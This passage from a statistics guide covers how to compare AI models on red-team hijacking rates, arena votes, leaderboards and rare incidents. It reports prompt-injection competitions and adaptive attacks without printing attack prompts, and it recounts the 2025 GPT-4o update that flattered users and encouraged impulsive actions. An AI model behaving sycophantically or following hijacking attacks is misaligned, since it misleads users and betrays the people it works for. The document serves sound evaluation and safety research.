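where ρ is the correlation between results in the same cluster. It is 0 if they are no more alike than results from different clusters, and 1 if they are always the same. Suppose a red team makes 500 attempts, ten on each of 50 behaviours, and ρ is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the 500 attempts are worth about 179 independent ones, and the standard error is 1.67 times what the simple formula gives. (For a paired comparison, ρ describes the differences between the two models' results.)

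This is a lack of precision, and fixing it requires testing more behaviours rather than making more attempts on the same ones. Making 100 attempts on each of the same 50 behaviours would raise the total to 5,000 but the effective number to only 240, and no number of further attempts could raise it above 50/0.2 = 250. Testing 500 different behaviours once each would give an effective number of 500.

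Repeated attempts at the same task can be strongly correlated. In CAISI's hijacking test, the success rate rose only from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25, because attacks on some tasks nearly always failed. If each attempt had had an independent 57% chance of success, 25 attempts would almost always have included a success.

An evaluator can allow for clusters by treating each one as a single unit. *Trivial Prompt Reframing Bypasses Safety Guardrails in Google's MedGemma-4B* (2026) reports a test that asked each question three times in each version. It reduces the three answers to a majority vote before applying McNemar's test, and calculates intervals by resampling whole questions instead of single answers. If the same attackers work on many behaviours, the evaluator has to allow for clustering by both attacker and behaviour.

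### When attackers adapt to each model

Real attackers change their approach when a model resists. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute tested the effect of this on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor. Their red teamers developed new attacks for this model on some tasks and tried them on others. The success rate rose from 11% for the strongest existing attack to 81%. An evaluator who used only the old attacks would have greatly overestimated the model's security.

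But once attackers adapt, the two models no longer receive the same prompts. The evaluator can no longer count discordant pairs, and the measured difference now includes any difference in the attackers' skill, time and luck. If a team spends a week attacking A and a day attacking B, a lower success rate against B is weak evidence that B is more robust.

The evaluator can pair results by attacker and scenario instead of by prompt. Each attacker tries the same scenarios on both models, with the same limit on attempts. The order is random because attackers learn from the first model they try. The outcome is whether the attacker succeeds within the limit, and a pair is discordant when only one model fails. The verdict then applies to attackers with similar skill and resources.

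CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) follows part of this approach in evaluating GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. For each model, CAISI picked the most effective of 31 public attacks on one set of scenarios and measured its success rate on another, so that a lucky choice wouldn't inflate the rate. It also ran an automated search for new attacks five times per model, on a single attacker task. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 is "probably more robust" to hijacking than other open-weight models. Five runs per model can support a verdict if every run on one model has a higher attack success rate than every run on the other (the exact two-sided p-value would be 0.8%), but only for that one task. "Probably" is a reasonable hedge, but CAISI gives no margin or error rate that would let a buyer act on the conclusion.

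### Which claims survive in a public competition?

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition in which 464 people tried to hijack agents built on 13 models. They made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Afterwards, the organisers selected 2,679 successful attacks and ran them against all the models, leaving out some attacks for models without image support. The table applies the tests above to five claims readers might base on the results.

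| Claim | Success rates | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 is more robust than Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.5% and 8.5% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro is the least robust model | Highest in the competition, third highest on reused attacks | Only for attackers who adapt to the model |
| Opus 4.5 is more robust than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.5% and 1.0% | No decision, for lack of precision |
| Sonnet 4.5 is more robust than Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.0% and 1.3% | Withheld, because the settings differed |
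| Kimi K2 is more robust with thinking than without | 30% and 35% on reused attacks | No decision from the totals alone |

The gap between Opus and Gemini doesn't depend on treating attempts as independent. Participants broke Gemini in all 37 scenarios of the main competition and Opus in 13, so they broke only Gemini in 24 scenarios and only Opus in none. If the models were equally robust, a split that lopsided would occur about once in 8 million comparisons. Gemini did receive more attempts (19,600 compared with 12,000), but the gap also appears in the reused attacks. After excluding attacks that participants had originally used against either model, at least 35% of the rest succeeded against Gemini and at most 3% against Opus.

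Gemini's last place is less certain. Reused attacks succeeded more often against Qwen3 VL (53%) and Nova 1 Premier (51%) than against Gemini (45%). The competition ranking measures how models hold up against attackers who work on them directly, while the reused-attack ranking measures how they hold up against attacks that worked elsewhere. Gemini's competition rate also depends heavily on computer-use scenarios, which three of the other models couldn't attempt.

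Whether the half-point gap between Opus and Sonnet is significant depends on clustering, because attempts by the same attacker may be correlated. If both models received 12,000 attempts and all were independent, the gap would be 4.5 standard errors from zero. But most models had only 130 to 160 attackers, who made roughly 80 attempts each. By a rough calculation that ignores attackers who tried both models, a correlation of 0.06 between one person's attempts would make the gap non-significant. The uncertainty is probably larger than this calculation suggests, since the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of all activity. More attackers would reduce it, and a paired analysis of those who tried both models might too.

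More attackers wouldn't make the comparison of Sonnet and Haiku fair, because the organisers turned off thinking, the reasoning that a model does before it answers, for Sonnet but not for Haiku. Kimi K2's results suggest that thinking can affect robustness. The comparison of Kimi K2 with and without thinking uses the same attacks on the same model, so the organisers could probably settle it by publishing the discordant pairs for each scenario.

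Participants in the competition saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging, and they submitted only about a quarter of attempts. Every published rate counts the rest as failures. If participants overlooked more successes against some models than others, the rates would differ partly for that reason.

Dziemian and colleagues argue that the differences reflect the models instead of uneven attention, because models with more attackers didn't have higher attack success rates. This evidence supports their argument only partly, since the number of attackers doesn't measure their skill or persistence. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* concludes that the models "differed sharply" in how many successful attacks participants found. That is right for the two ends of the ranking, but the published totals don't support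 ranking all 13 models.

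## How should preference arenas and leaderboards report models they cannot separate?

A preference arena compares models by asking people which of two answers they like better. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a site where a visitor types a prompt, reads the answers of two anonymous models, and votes for one of them or for a tie. The site turns the votes into a leaderboard. Because a leaderboard gives every model its own place, it has no obvious way to show that the votes can't separate two models.

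### From votes to ratings

Most arenas use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each competitor a strength π. The probability that A beats B is A's share of their combined strength:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{\pi_A}{\pi_A + \pi_B} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}.$$

R is the same strength on the Elo scale, where 400 points mean odds of 10 to 1.

Suppose A wins 120 of 200 votes against B, B wins 120 of 200 against C, and A and C never meet. The odds in each pairing are 1.5 to 1, which puts the winner 70 points ahead. The formula multiplies the odds to get 2.25 to 1 for A against C, which predicts that A would win 69% of their votes. The 95% interval for A's lead over B runs from 21 to 120 points, and the interval for its lead over C runs from 71 to 210. The second interval is wider because it combines the errors of both pairings. It also depends on one number being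 enough to describe each model. If C were unusually good at the kind of prompt where A is weak, the prediction would be wrong.

Arenas need such indirect comparisons because most pairs of models are never compared directly. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, analysed 1.37 million Chatbot Arena votes on 129 models. Only 3,455 of the 8,256 possible pairs had any votes, and those pairs averaged about 400 votes each. The table shows how many direct votes, not counting ties, a two-sided 5% test needs for 80% power.

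| Lead (points) | Expected share of wins | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64.0% | 100 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 380 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 2,400 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 9,500 |

About a fifth of the votes were ties, so an average pair had about 320 decisive votes. Those votes alone would be enough to reliably detect a lead of about 55 points. Votes against shared opponents add evidence, but adjacent models near the top of a leaderboard are often much less than 55 points apart.

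### What to do with tied votes

The Bradley–Terry formula has no term for ties. Suppose A wins 330 of 1,000 votes against B, B wins 270, and 400 are ties. An analyst can drop the ties, which gives A 55% of the remaining 600 votes, or count each tie as half a win for each model, as Chiang and colleagues do, which gives A 53% of all 1,000.

The remaining option is to model the ties. Agresti (1992) describes a 1967 formula by Rao and Kupper, who extended Bradley–Terry to allow a "no preference" answer, and a related one that Davidson published in 1970. In Rao and Kupper's version, the voter calls a tie when the difference they perceive is below a threshold:

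$$P(\text{A wins}) = \frac{\pi_A}{\pi_A + \nu\pi_B}, \qquad P(\text{B wins}) = \frac{\pi_B}{\nu\pi_A + \pi_B}.$$

The rest of the probability goes to ties. The number ν is at least 1, and a larger ν means more ties. Davidson instead sets the three outcomes in fixed proportion:

$$P(\text{A wins}) : P(\text{B wins}) : P(\text{tie}) = \pi_A : \pi_B : \nu\sqrt{\pi_A \pi_B}.$$

The table shows what each treatment makes of the same 1,000 votes.

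| Treatment of ties | A's lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 35 | 7 to 63 |
| Count half | 21 | 4 to 38 |
| Rao and Kupper (ν = 2.34) | 25 | 5 to 45 |
| Davidson (ν = 1.34) | 35 | 7 to 63 |

The size of the lead varies by two-thirds across the rows, but it is always about 2.45 standard errors from zero, so every treatment of ties gives a verdict for A. However, a margin in rating points means something different in each row, so the evaluator has to set the margin and the treatment of ties together.

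Counting each tie as half a win can still lead to the wrong conclusion if the analyst miscalculates the standard error. Treating the result as 530 wins in 1,000 win-or-lose votes puts it only 1.90 standard errors from an even split, which is too few for a decision. That calculation overstates the standard error because ties, which always count as exactly half, reduce the variation in the scores.

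As in the red-team test, a comparison can reach a verdict despite many ties. It can also end in no decision without any ties, as when 1,000 votes split 510 to 490 (p = 0.55).

When many models are fitted together, ties affect the ratings because the analyst usually assumes the same tie parameter, ν, for every pair. Ameli and colleagues found that this assumption fit the arena data poorly, with both original formulas missing the observed tie rates by more than 10%. Letting each model have its own tendency to produce ties reduced the error by two orders of magnitude. The top models kept the same order under every formula they tried, but the order further down changed.

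### What a tie says about two models

Both formulas assume that ties are most common between evenly matched models. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, using three sets of arena votes in which 30% to 40% were draws. In the largest, with 106,000 votes, the draw rate hardly depended on how far apart the ratings were. Even among the most unequal tenth of pairings, a draw was only 4% to 11% less likely.

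With the values of ν above, Rao and Kupper's formula predicts that ties fall from 40% between equal models to 31% at a gap of 200 points, while Davidson's predicts a fall to 36%. The arena data look more like Davidson's flatter curve, though the rating gaps in the data may differ from the 200 points used here.

Draws depended more on the prompt. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. Two competent models give the same answer to an easy factual question, even if one is better overall.

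They also replayed the votes in order and predicted each result from the ratings so far. Some rating systems move two models' ratings closer together after every draw. Skipping that step improved predictions by a relative 0.5% to 3%, depending on the system, while skipping the same number of votes at random made no difference. This small improvement would be hard to explain if draws were good evidence of equal ability. A high tie rate is therefore a poor reason to call two models practically equivalent. For example, a safety arena full of requests that every model refuses would have a high tie rate whatever the models' abilities.

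### Judges that decline to choose

When human votes are too expensive, evaluators use a language model as the judge. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) let such a judge decline to choose between two answers. To measure its confidence, they prompt it once per annotator, each time with examples of that annotator's preferences, and average the resulting probabilities. If the average falls below a threshold, a stronger model takes over. If the strongest model's confidence is also too low, the pair gets no preference.

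They set the threshold on 500 pairs with human labels. Starting from the strictest threshold, they lower it step by step and calculate a 90% upper bound on the rate at which the judge disagrees with people. They stop before the bound passes the chosen limit. With a limit of 15%, a threshold at which the judge disagrees on 30 of 300 pairs is acceptable, since the bound is about 12.6%. A threshold with 40 disagreements is not acceptable, because the bound is about 16%, even though the measured rate is 13.3%.

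The limit applies to the choices the judge makes, so it guarantees a bound on the error rate among verdicts, which an ordinary significance level does not control. On Chatbot Arena prompts with a target of 85% agreement, the judges chose a winner in 63.2% of pairs and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. Accepting GPT-4's choice whenever it reported at least 85% confidence gave verdicts on 95.2% of pairs but met the target in only 0.1% of splits.

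The skipped pairs were also harder for people, with annotators agreeing with their majority 81.5% of the time on those pairs and 90.2% on the others. A comparison that leaves out the skipped pairs therefore mainly covers prompts where one answer is fairly clearly better, and the report should include this caveat.

Declining makes individual choices more reliable, but it probably doesn't reduce the number of answer pairs an evaluator has to collect. GPT-4 agreed with people on 78.5% of pairs when it had to choose. If its errors fall equally on both models, they shrink any lead to 57% of its true size. The judges that could decline agreed on 85.8%, which shrinks the lead to 72%. Each of their choices is then worth about 1.6 forced ones, but they make only 63% as many, so the two effects cancel. (This assumes the true lead is the same on skipped and judged pairs.)

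### Why the verdicts don't form a list

Twenty models make 190 pairs. If all the models were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce 9.5 false winners on average. The family-wise error rate is the probability of making at least one false claim across the leaderboard. The simplest way to keep it below 5% is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of pairs. Each two-sided test then has a level of 0.026% and requires a lead of 3.65 standard errors instead of 1.96. Reaching 80% power takes about 2.6 times as many votes as an uncorrected test.

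The Benjamini–Hochberg rule described earlier is less strict because it limits only the expected share of false claims. That may be enough for a developer screening many candidates, but a public leaderboard has a stronger reason to limit the family-wise error, since a reader may act on a single comparison.

With any correction, only some pairs will have a verdict. Suppose a verdict requires a lead of 25 points and three models have ratings of 1,230, 1,215 and 1,200.

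| Model | Rating | Better than | Worse than | No decision against | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,230 | C | – | B | 1–2 |
| B | 1,215 | – | – | A, C | 1–3 |
| C | 1,200 | – | A | B | 2–3 |

Suppose model A is better than model C, but model B can't be separated from either. These verdicts form a partial order, which ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. Placing B in a numbered list would mean inventing two verdicts. Calling B "tied" with both would also be wrong, because it would imply that A and C are tied with each other.

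A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models shown to be better than it, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number shown to be worse. Some leaderboards use tiers instead, which are easier to misread. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) puts a model one tier below the lowest-tier model shown to be better than it. If the only decided pair is A over C, then A and B share the first tier and C is in the second, although nobody has shown that B is better than C. Reporting possible ranks with a list of the undecided pairs avoids this problem.

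### Three methods for leaderboards that keep changing

Leaderboards change as results arrive, so the guarantee has to hold when the results are checked repeatedly, as well as across many pairs. Three methods from 2026 provide this by keeping an e-process (the imaginary bettor's wealth described earlier) for each direction of each pair. They differ in the data they use and in how they correct for many pairs.

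*Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* introduces SERPANT, which works on arena votes. It uses the results so far to choose which models to pair next, as in a tournament, so that pairs that are hard to separate get more votes. According to Khosravi and Huo, it uses a Bonferroni correction over the directions. Three models have six directions, so a bettor's wealth has to reach 6 × 20 = 120 instead of 20. The method then adds any rankings that follow logically from the ones it has found, such as A over C from A over B and B over C.

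Khosravi and Huo cover benchmarks on which every model answers the same questions. They list every possible ordering of the models, including ties, which gives 13 orderings for three models. If an ordering is true, certain claims must be false, and bets on those claims shouldn't make money. The method eliminates an ordering once the average wealth of the bettors against it reaches 20. The leaderboard then shows only what all the remaining orderings have in common.

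Suppose the wealth has reached 100 for A over C, 50 for A over B and 50 for B over C, with almost nothing in the other three directions. The Bonferroni rule gives no verdict, because 100 is below 120. But any ordering that contradicts A over C also contradicts A over B or B over C, so the evidence for those claims counts against it too. The hardest ordering to eliminate is the one with all three models tied. It contradicts all six claims, and their average wealth is 200/6, or about 33, which is still high enough to eliminate it. All the orderings that contradict A over C are therefore eliminated, and A over C gets a verdict. B stays undecided against both, as in the table above.

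*Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different source of noise. A model that samples its answers gets a different score each time it takes the same test. The paper's method, BB-EDGE, runs the whole benchmark repeatedly and draws an arrow from one model to another once the first is better by more than a chosen margin. A pair with no arrow stays "unresolved". The correction starts with a threshold of 20 and adds the shortfall of every direction whose wealth, or accumulated evidence, is still below 20. In the example, three directions have almost no wealth, so the threshold is about 20 + 3 × 20 = 80, and the wealth for A over C passes it.

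| | SERPANT | Rank confidence sequences | BB-EDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Arena votes, on pairs chosen along the way | All models' scores on shared questions | Repeated runs of a whole benchmark |
| Meaning of a verdict | One model is preferred | One model has the higher average score | One model's expected score is higher by more than the margin |
| A over C in the example | No decision | Verdict | Verdict |

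The last row compares only the corrections, since the three methods would never receive the same data. An arena can't use rank confidence sequences because they require a score on every question for every model the evaluator hasn't yet retired.

BB-EDGE is the only one of the three with a margin in its main test, and the margins add up along chains of arrows. With a 2-point margin, arrows from A to B and from B to C show that A beats C by more than 4 points. However, "unresolved" can mean either too few runs or a true gap inside the margin, and in the second case no number of runs will produce an arrow. To tell the two apart, a reader needs an interval for the gap.

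On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, BB-EDGE reached a verdict on 41 of 45 pairs of models after two runs. In a separate check, a single run ranked the models differently from 20 runs in 9 of 20 cases, always because of the same three closely matched models. These verdicts apply only to this benchmark's existing questions. They also require the runs to be independent. Gao and colleagues warn that nobody can verify this from the scores alone, since a shared cache, for example, could return the same answers twice.

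### How much of a ranking stays undecided

Khosravi and Huo simulated six models answering 2,000 questions, with 200 looks at the results along the way. The models were equally good, so any claim that one was better was false. Ordinary rank intervals, corrected for the number of pairs but not for the number of looks, had a nominal error rate of 5%. They produced at least one false claim in 30% of runs with the exact McNemar test and in 51% with a normal approximation. The new method did so in 1.6%. With a single planned look, the ordinary intervals produced false claims in only 3.3% and 3.6% of runs, respectively, so the repeated looks caused the higher error rates.

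This kind of error is most common when the models are exactly equal. When each model differed from the next by 0.4 percentage points, the ordinary intervals had lower error rates, at 4.6% and 11.7% of runs, because many premature claims happened to have the right direction.

They then replayed results from 395 language models on six public benchmarks, with the questions in random order. The table shows the share of model pairs still undecided, excluding pairs with identical final scores.

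| Benchmark | Top 20 models, halfway | Top 20, at the end | All 395 models, halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 50% | 1% | 14% |
| HellaSwag | 51% | 4% | 23% |
| GSM8K | 78% | 4% | 22% |
| TruthfulQA | 83% | 18% | 45% |
| WinoGrande | 98% | 15% | 74% |
| ARC-Challenge | 100% | 18% | 52% |

Half the questions in ARC-Challenge were enough to separate about half of all model pairs on the full leaderboard, but none of the pairs among the top 20. Buyers look at the top of a leaderboard, where the evidence for ranking one model above another is weakest.

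By the end of the test, the models' order on that benchmark can be calculated directly from the results, so the pairs still undecided show how cautious the betting method is. If the claim were about new questions of the same kind, more pairs would probably be undecided than the table shows.

A narrower question, such as which models belong on a buyer's shortlist, can be answered with much less data than a full ranking. Identifying which of the 395 models were in the top three on MMLU took 6.2% of the full evaluation, because the evaluator could stop testing most models early.

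### Removing a handful of votes

A confidence interval accounts for chance in which votes were collected, but it assumes that the votes are a fair sample of real preferences. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, asked how few of the most influential votes they could remove and still change the top-ranked model. They estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models, removed the votes that contributed most to the higher-rated model's lead, and recalculated all the ratings.

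| Arena | Votes removed to change the leader | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

On Chatbot Arena, the two votes were losses by GPT-4-1106-preview to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing them moved it ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. Upsets have the most influence because each vote moves a rating in proportion to how unexpected the result was. A loss that had a 5% chance moves it almost twice as much as a loss in an even match.

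The Chatbot Arena figure is less alarming than it looks, because even in a direct contest with only 1,000 decisive votes, a lead must be at least 62 votes to be significant. A lead that depends on two votes was almost certainly too small for a verdict, and an interval for the difference would have shown this. More worryingly, Huang and colleagues also found arenas where one model was the sole leader according to the intervals, but removing a small fraction of votes ended its sole lead.

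In the earlier example with 330 wins to 270, removing 13 of A's wins changes the verdict to no decision, and removing 61 reverses the lead. An arena could publish both numbers next to the interval. If its checks suggest that up to 1% of votes come from bots or careless users, that is 10 votes in 1,000. Even if all 10 were wins for A, removing them would still leave A ahead by enough for a verdict, though narrowly. Deliberate attacks can be larger. Huang and colleagues cite a study in which adding a few hundred votes, out of 1.7 million, changed the top of the Chatbot Arena leaderboard.

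They attribute MT-bench's more stable ranking to its expert judges and carefully written questions. But MT-bench covers only six models, and a larger gap between the top two would also stabilize the ranking, so the comparison doesn't establish that experts produce more stable rankings.

### When people prefer the less safe model

Even a verdict that passes all these checks shows only what people prefer. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that offline tests looked good and that the small share of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight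 to the users' response, completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

The users may well have preferred the new version. OpenAI had added a training signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback. If people tend to reward agreement, both training on their ratings and testing with them will favour sycophancy. Adding more users to the A/B test would only have made the measured preference more certain.

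The review did not compare the models on sycophancy, which is a weaker position than having a comparison that ends with no decision. A developer who wants to release a model because users prefer it could require a separate non-inferiority result on sycophancy, with its own prompts and margin. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over such behaviour even when A/B tests look good.

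## Can two models be compared on rare incidents?

Some failures are too rare for a test set to catch and appear only once many people use a model. An agent might delete a customer's files, or a chatbot might give someone dangerous instructions. To compare two models on such incidents, an evaluator needs each model's incident count and its exposure, which is the amount of use the count covers, in units such as conversations or agent hours.

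### Splitting a total between two models

Suppose model A has had 9 incidents and model B has had 3, each in one million conversations, so A's measured rate is three times B's. If incidents occur independently and at a constant rate λ, the number of incidents in an exposure t follows a Poisson distribution with mean μ = λt.

Neither true rate is known, which makes it hard to calculate how surprising these counts would be if the rates were equal. Przyborowski and Wilenski solved this problem in 1940 by taking the total number of incidents as given. Cousins, Linnemann and Tucker, in *Evaluation of three methods for calculating statistical significance*, set out the derivation for physicists who want to know whether a detector has recorded more than background noise. The probability of seeing a incidents with A and b with B is the product of two Poisson probabilities. With n = a + b, it can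 be rearranged as

$$\frac{e^{-\mu_A}\mu_A^{a}}{a!}\cdot\frac{e^{-\mu_B}\mu_B^{b}}{b!} = \frac{e^{-(\mu_A+\mu_B)}(\mu_A+\mu_B)^{n}}{n!}\cdot\binom{n}{a}\,q^{a}(1-q)^{b}, \qquad q = \frac{\mu_A}{\mu_A+\mu_B}.$$

The first factor on the right is the probability of n incidents in total, which depends only on how common incidents are overall. The second is the probability of the split between the models, as if each incident were a coin toss that lands on A with probability q. With equal exposure and equal rates, q is one half, so this is the same test the red team used on its discordant pairs.

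A fair coin tossed 12 times lands on A at least 9 times with probability 299/4,096, or 7.3%. This is above both Kaiser's 2.5% threshold and Jones and Tukey's 5% threshold, so the comparison returns no decision. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates is 0.75 to about 17.

The table shows the smallest lead that gives a verdict when the evaluator allows a 2.5% error in each direction.

| Total incidents | Closest split that gives a verdict | Ratio of measured rates |
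|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | None | – |
| 6 | 6 to 0 | – |
| 12 | 10 to 2 | 5 |
| 20 | 15 to 5 | 3 |
| 50 | 33 to 17 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 61 to 39 | 1.6 |

With five incidents, even a 5 to 0 split has a one-sided probability of 3.1%, so no result can produce a verdict. If A's true rate is three times B's, 12 incidents still leave the comparison undecided 61% of the time. An 80% chance of a verdict takes about 30 incidents for a threefold difference and about 70 for a twofold one. If the true rates are three incidents and one incident per million conversations, collecting 30 incidents takes about 7.5 million conversations with each model.

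Cousins and colleagues recommend wider use of this test but warn that it can be very conservative when counts are low. With eight incidents, for example, only an 8 to 0 split is enough to declare a winner, so when two models are equally safe, one is wrongly declared safer 0.8% of the time instead of the permitted 5%.

A Bayesian analysis is less cautious than the exact test. Doi (2016), in *Bayesian index of superiority and the p-value of the conditional test*, proves that, with a standard non-informative prior, the probability that the safer-looking model is the worse one equals the exact test's p-value with one incident fewer for that model. For 9 against 3, the probability that B is worse is therefore the p-value for 9 against 2, or 3.3%. B would then get the verdict under Jones and Tukey's threshold, but there would still be no verdict under Kaiser's.

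The same 12 incidents can support the weaker claim that B's rate is less than twice A's. Doi also covers tests against a ratio other than one, which suit a margin stated as a ratio. If B's rate were twice A's, each incident would have a one-in-three chance of coming from A, and 9 or more of the 12 would come from A only 0.4% of the time. The evaluator can therefore conclude that B is non-inferior under a twofold margin. Showing that two equally safe models are within a factor of two of each other takes roughly 70 incidents.

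Incidents can come in clusters, as red-team attempts do. Suppose a faulty update or a persistent user causes three incidents at a time, and the counts are 27 and 9. Counting these as 36 separate incidents gives a one-sided probability of 0.2% and a clear verdict. But they should be counted as 12 batches, which gives the 9 to 3 split again.

### Unequal exposure

Two models rarely get the same amount of use. If the true rates are equal, A's expected share of the incidents is its share of the exposure, as *Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates* (2020) explains:

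$$q = \frac{t_A}{t_A + t_B}.$$

The 9 to 3 split can then mean quite different things.

| Conversations with A | Conversations with B | A's expected share | A's rate divided by B's | One-sided probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 million | 67% | 1.5 | 39% |
| 1 million | 1 million | 50% | 3 | 7.3% |
| 1 million | 2 million | 33% | 6 | 0.4% |

The minimum of six incidents applies only to equal exposure. Suppose a developer gives a new model 10% of its traffic. If the two models are equally safe, the probability that the first two incidents both involve the new model is 0.1², or 1%, which is low enough for a verdict against it. A verdict in its favour would take at least 36 incidents, even if all of them involved the old model, because 0.9³⁵ is slightly above 2.5%. A small trial release can therefore reveal a much worse model quickly, but it can hardly ever show that a model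 is better.

### What zero incidents show

A model with no observed incidents could still have a true incident rate above zero. If the rate is λ per conversation, the chance of seeing no incidents in t conversations is e^(−λt), which falls to 5% when λt is about 3. The 95% upper confidence bound on the rate is therefore about 3/t, a result called the rule of three. For a model with no incidents in one million conversations, the bound is about 3 per million.

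An evaluator can't rank two models by these limits. If A has had no incidents in 3 million conversations and B has had none in 300,000, their upper limits are 1 and 10 per million, but the limits differ only because A has been used more. The evaluator can still establish that two models with no incidents are practically equivalent. If each has had one million conversations without an incident, the evaluator can reject a difference of 3 per million or more in either direction, with a 5% error rate.

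The same reasoning applies to red-team tests. Kaur compares a harm rate p with half that rate. The likelihood ratio for a clean result on n independent prompts is

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^{n}.$$

For 520 prompts and a rate of 0.1%, this is 0.77, the inverse of the factor of 1.3 given earlier. Someone who initially thought rates of 0.1% and 0.05% were equally likely would lower the probability of 0.1% only to 44%. A model that fails on one prompt in 1,000 has a 59.4% chance of passing all 520. The clean result does show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is at most 0.57%.

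| True harm rate | Chance of a clean result on 520 prompts | Clean prompts needed to shift the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 46,049 |

A single failure in 520 prompts can favor either the higher or the lower of two possible failure rates, depending on which rates are compared. It raises the odds of a 0.1% rate over a 0.05% rate by a factor of 1.54. But at a rate of 1%, the evaluator would expect about five failures, so seeing only one raises the odds of a 0.5% rate over a 1% rate by a factor of nearly seven.

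Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, and a security company might benefit if developers relied less on fixed benchmarks. But the figures above are correct (0.999⁵²⁰ is 0.594). The harm rate is more debatable, since Kaur has to assume it.

Comparing two models takes more data than showing that one of them is safe. A two-sided test at the 5% level needs about 47,000 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. Those prompts would produce about 70 failures across both models, matching the incident calculation for a twofold difference. For much rarer harms, few red teams could run enough prompts, so records of actual use become the main source of evidence.

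### Lessons from vaccine surveillance

A developer won't want to wait a year before looking at the incidents that have come in. Vaccine researchers have the same problem with rare side effects. The US Vaccine Safety Datalink, a network of health plans that share medical data, checks its counts every week with the maximised SPRT, which Kulldorff and colleagues published in full in 2011.

Lieu, Kulldorff and colleagues (2007), in *Real-Time Vaccine Safety Surveillance for the Early Detection of Adverse Events*, describe an early application. The ordinary SPRT tests equal risk against one specific alternative, such as a tenfold risk, and may react late or not at all if the true ratio is different. The maximised version uses whichever increase fits the data best. If c cases have occurred and μ were expected, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

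$$\mathrm{LLR} = c\,\ln\frac{c}{\mu} - (c-\mu) \quad \text{if } c > \mu, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

For a new model, μ would be the number of incidents expected at the old model's rate. Surveillance ends with a signal if the LLR exceeds a critical value, or without one if μ reaches an upper limit that the investigators set in advance. Without this limit, the LLR would eventually exceed any fixed critical value by chance alone.

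The first three rows of the table come from a study of a meningococcal vaccine. The fourth row is for MMRV, a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. Its counts were reported by MDedge, and its LLR is calculated from the formula.

| Event | Doses | Observed | Expected | LLR | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guillain–Barré syndrome | 119,972 | 0 | 0.18 | 0 | No signal |
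| Low platelet count | 83,204 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.74 | No signal (critical value 2.86) |
| Facial paralysis | 119,972 | 7 | 7.50 | 0 | No signal |
| Seizures after MMRV | 25,779 | 59 | 38 | 5.0 | Signal |

The two cases of low platelet count were 2.7 times the expected number, but too few for a signal. They would have been enough if both had occurred by week 12, when the first one did. Only 0.083 cases were expected by then, so the log-likelihood ratio (LLR) would have been 4.45.

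"No signal" is a form of no decision, and the strength of the evidence behind it can vary widely. By a rough calculation that ignores the weekly looks, the facial paralysis data rule out a doubling of the risk, while the Guillain–Barré data can't rule out a seventeenfold increase (3/0.18). A developer who reports no signal should also give an upper limit on the increase in risk.

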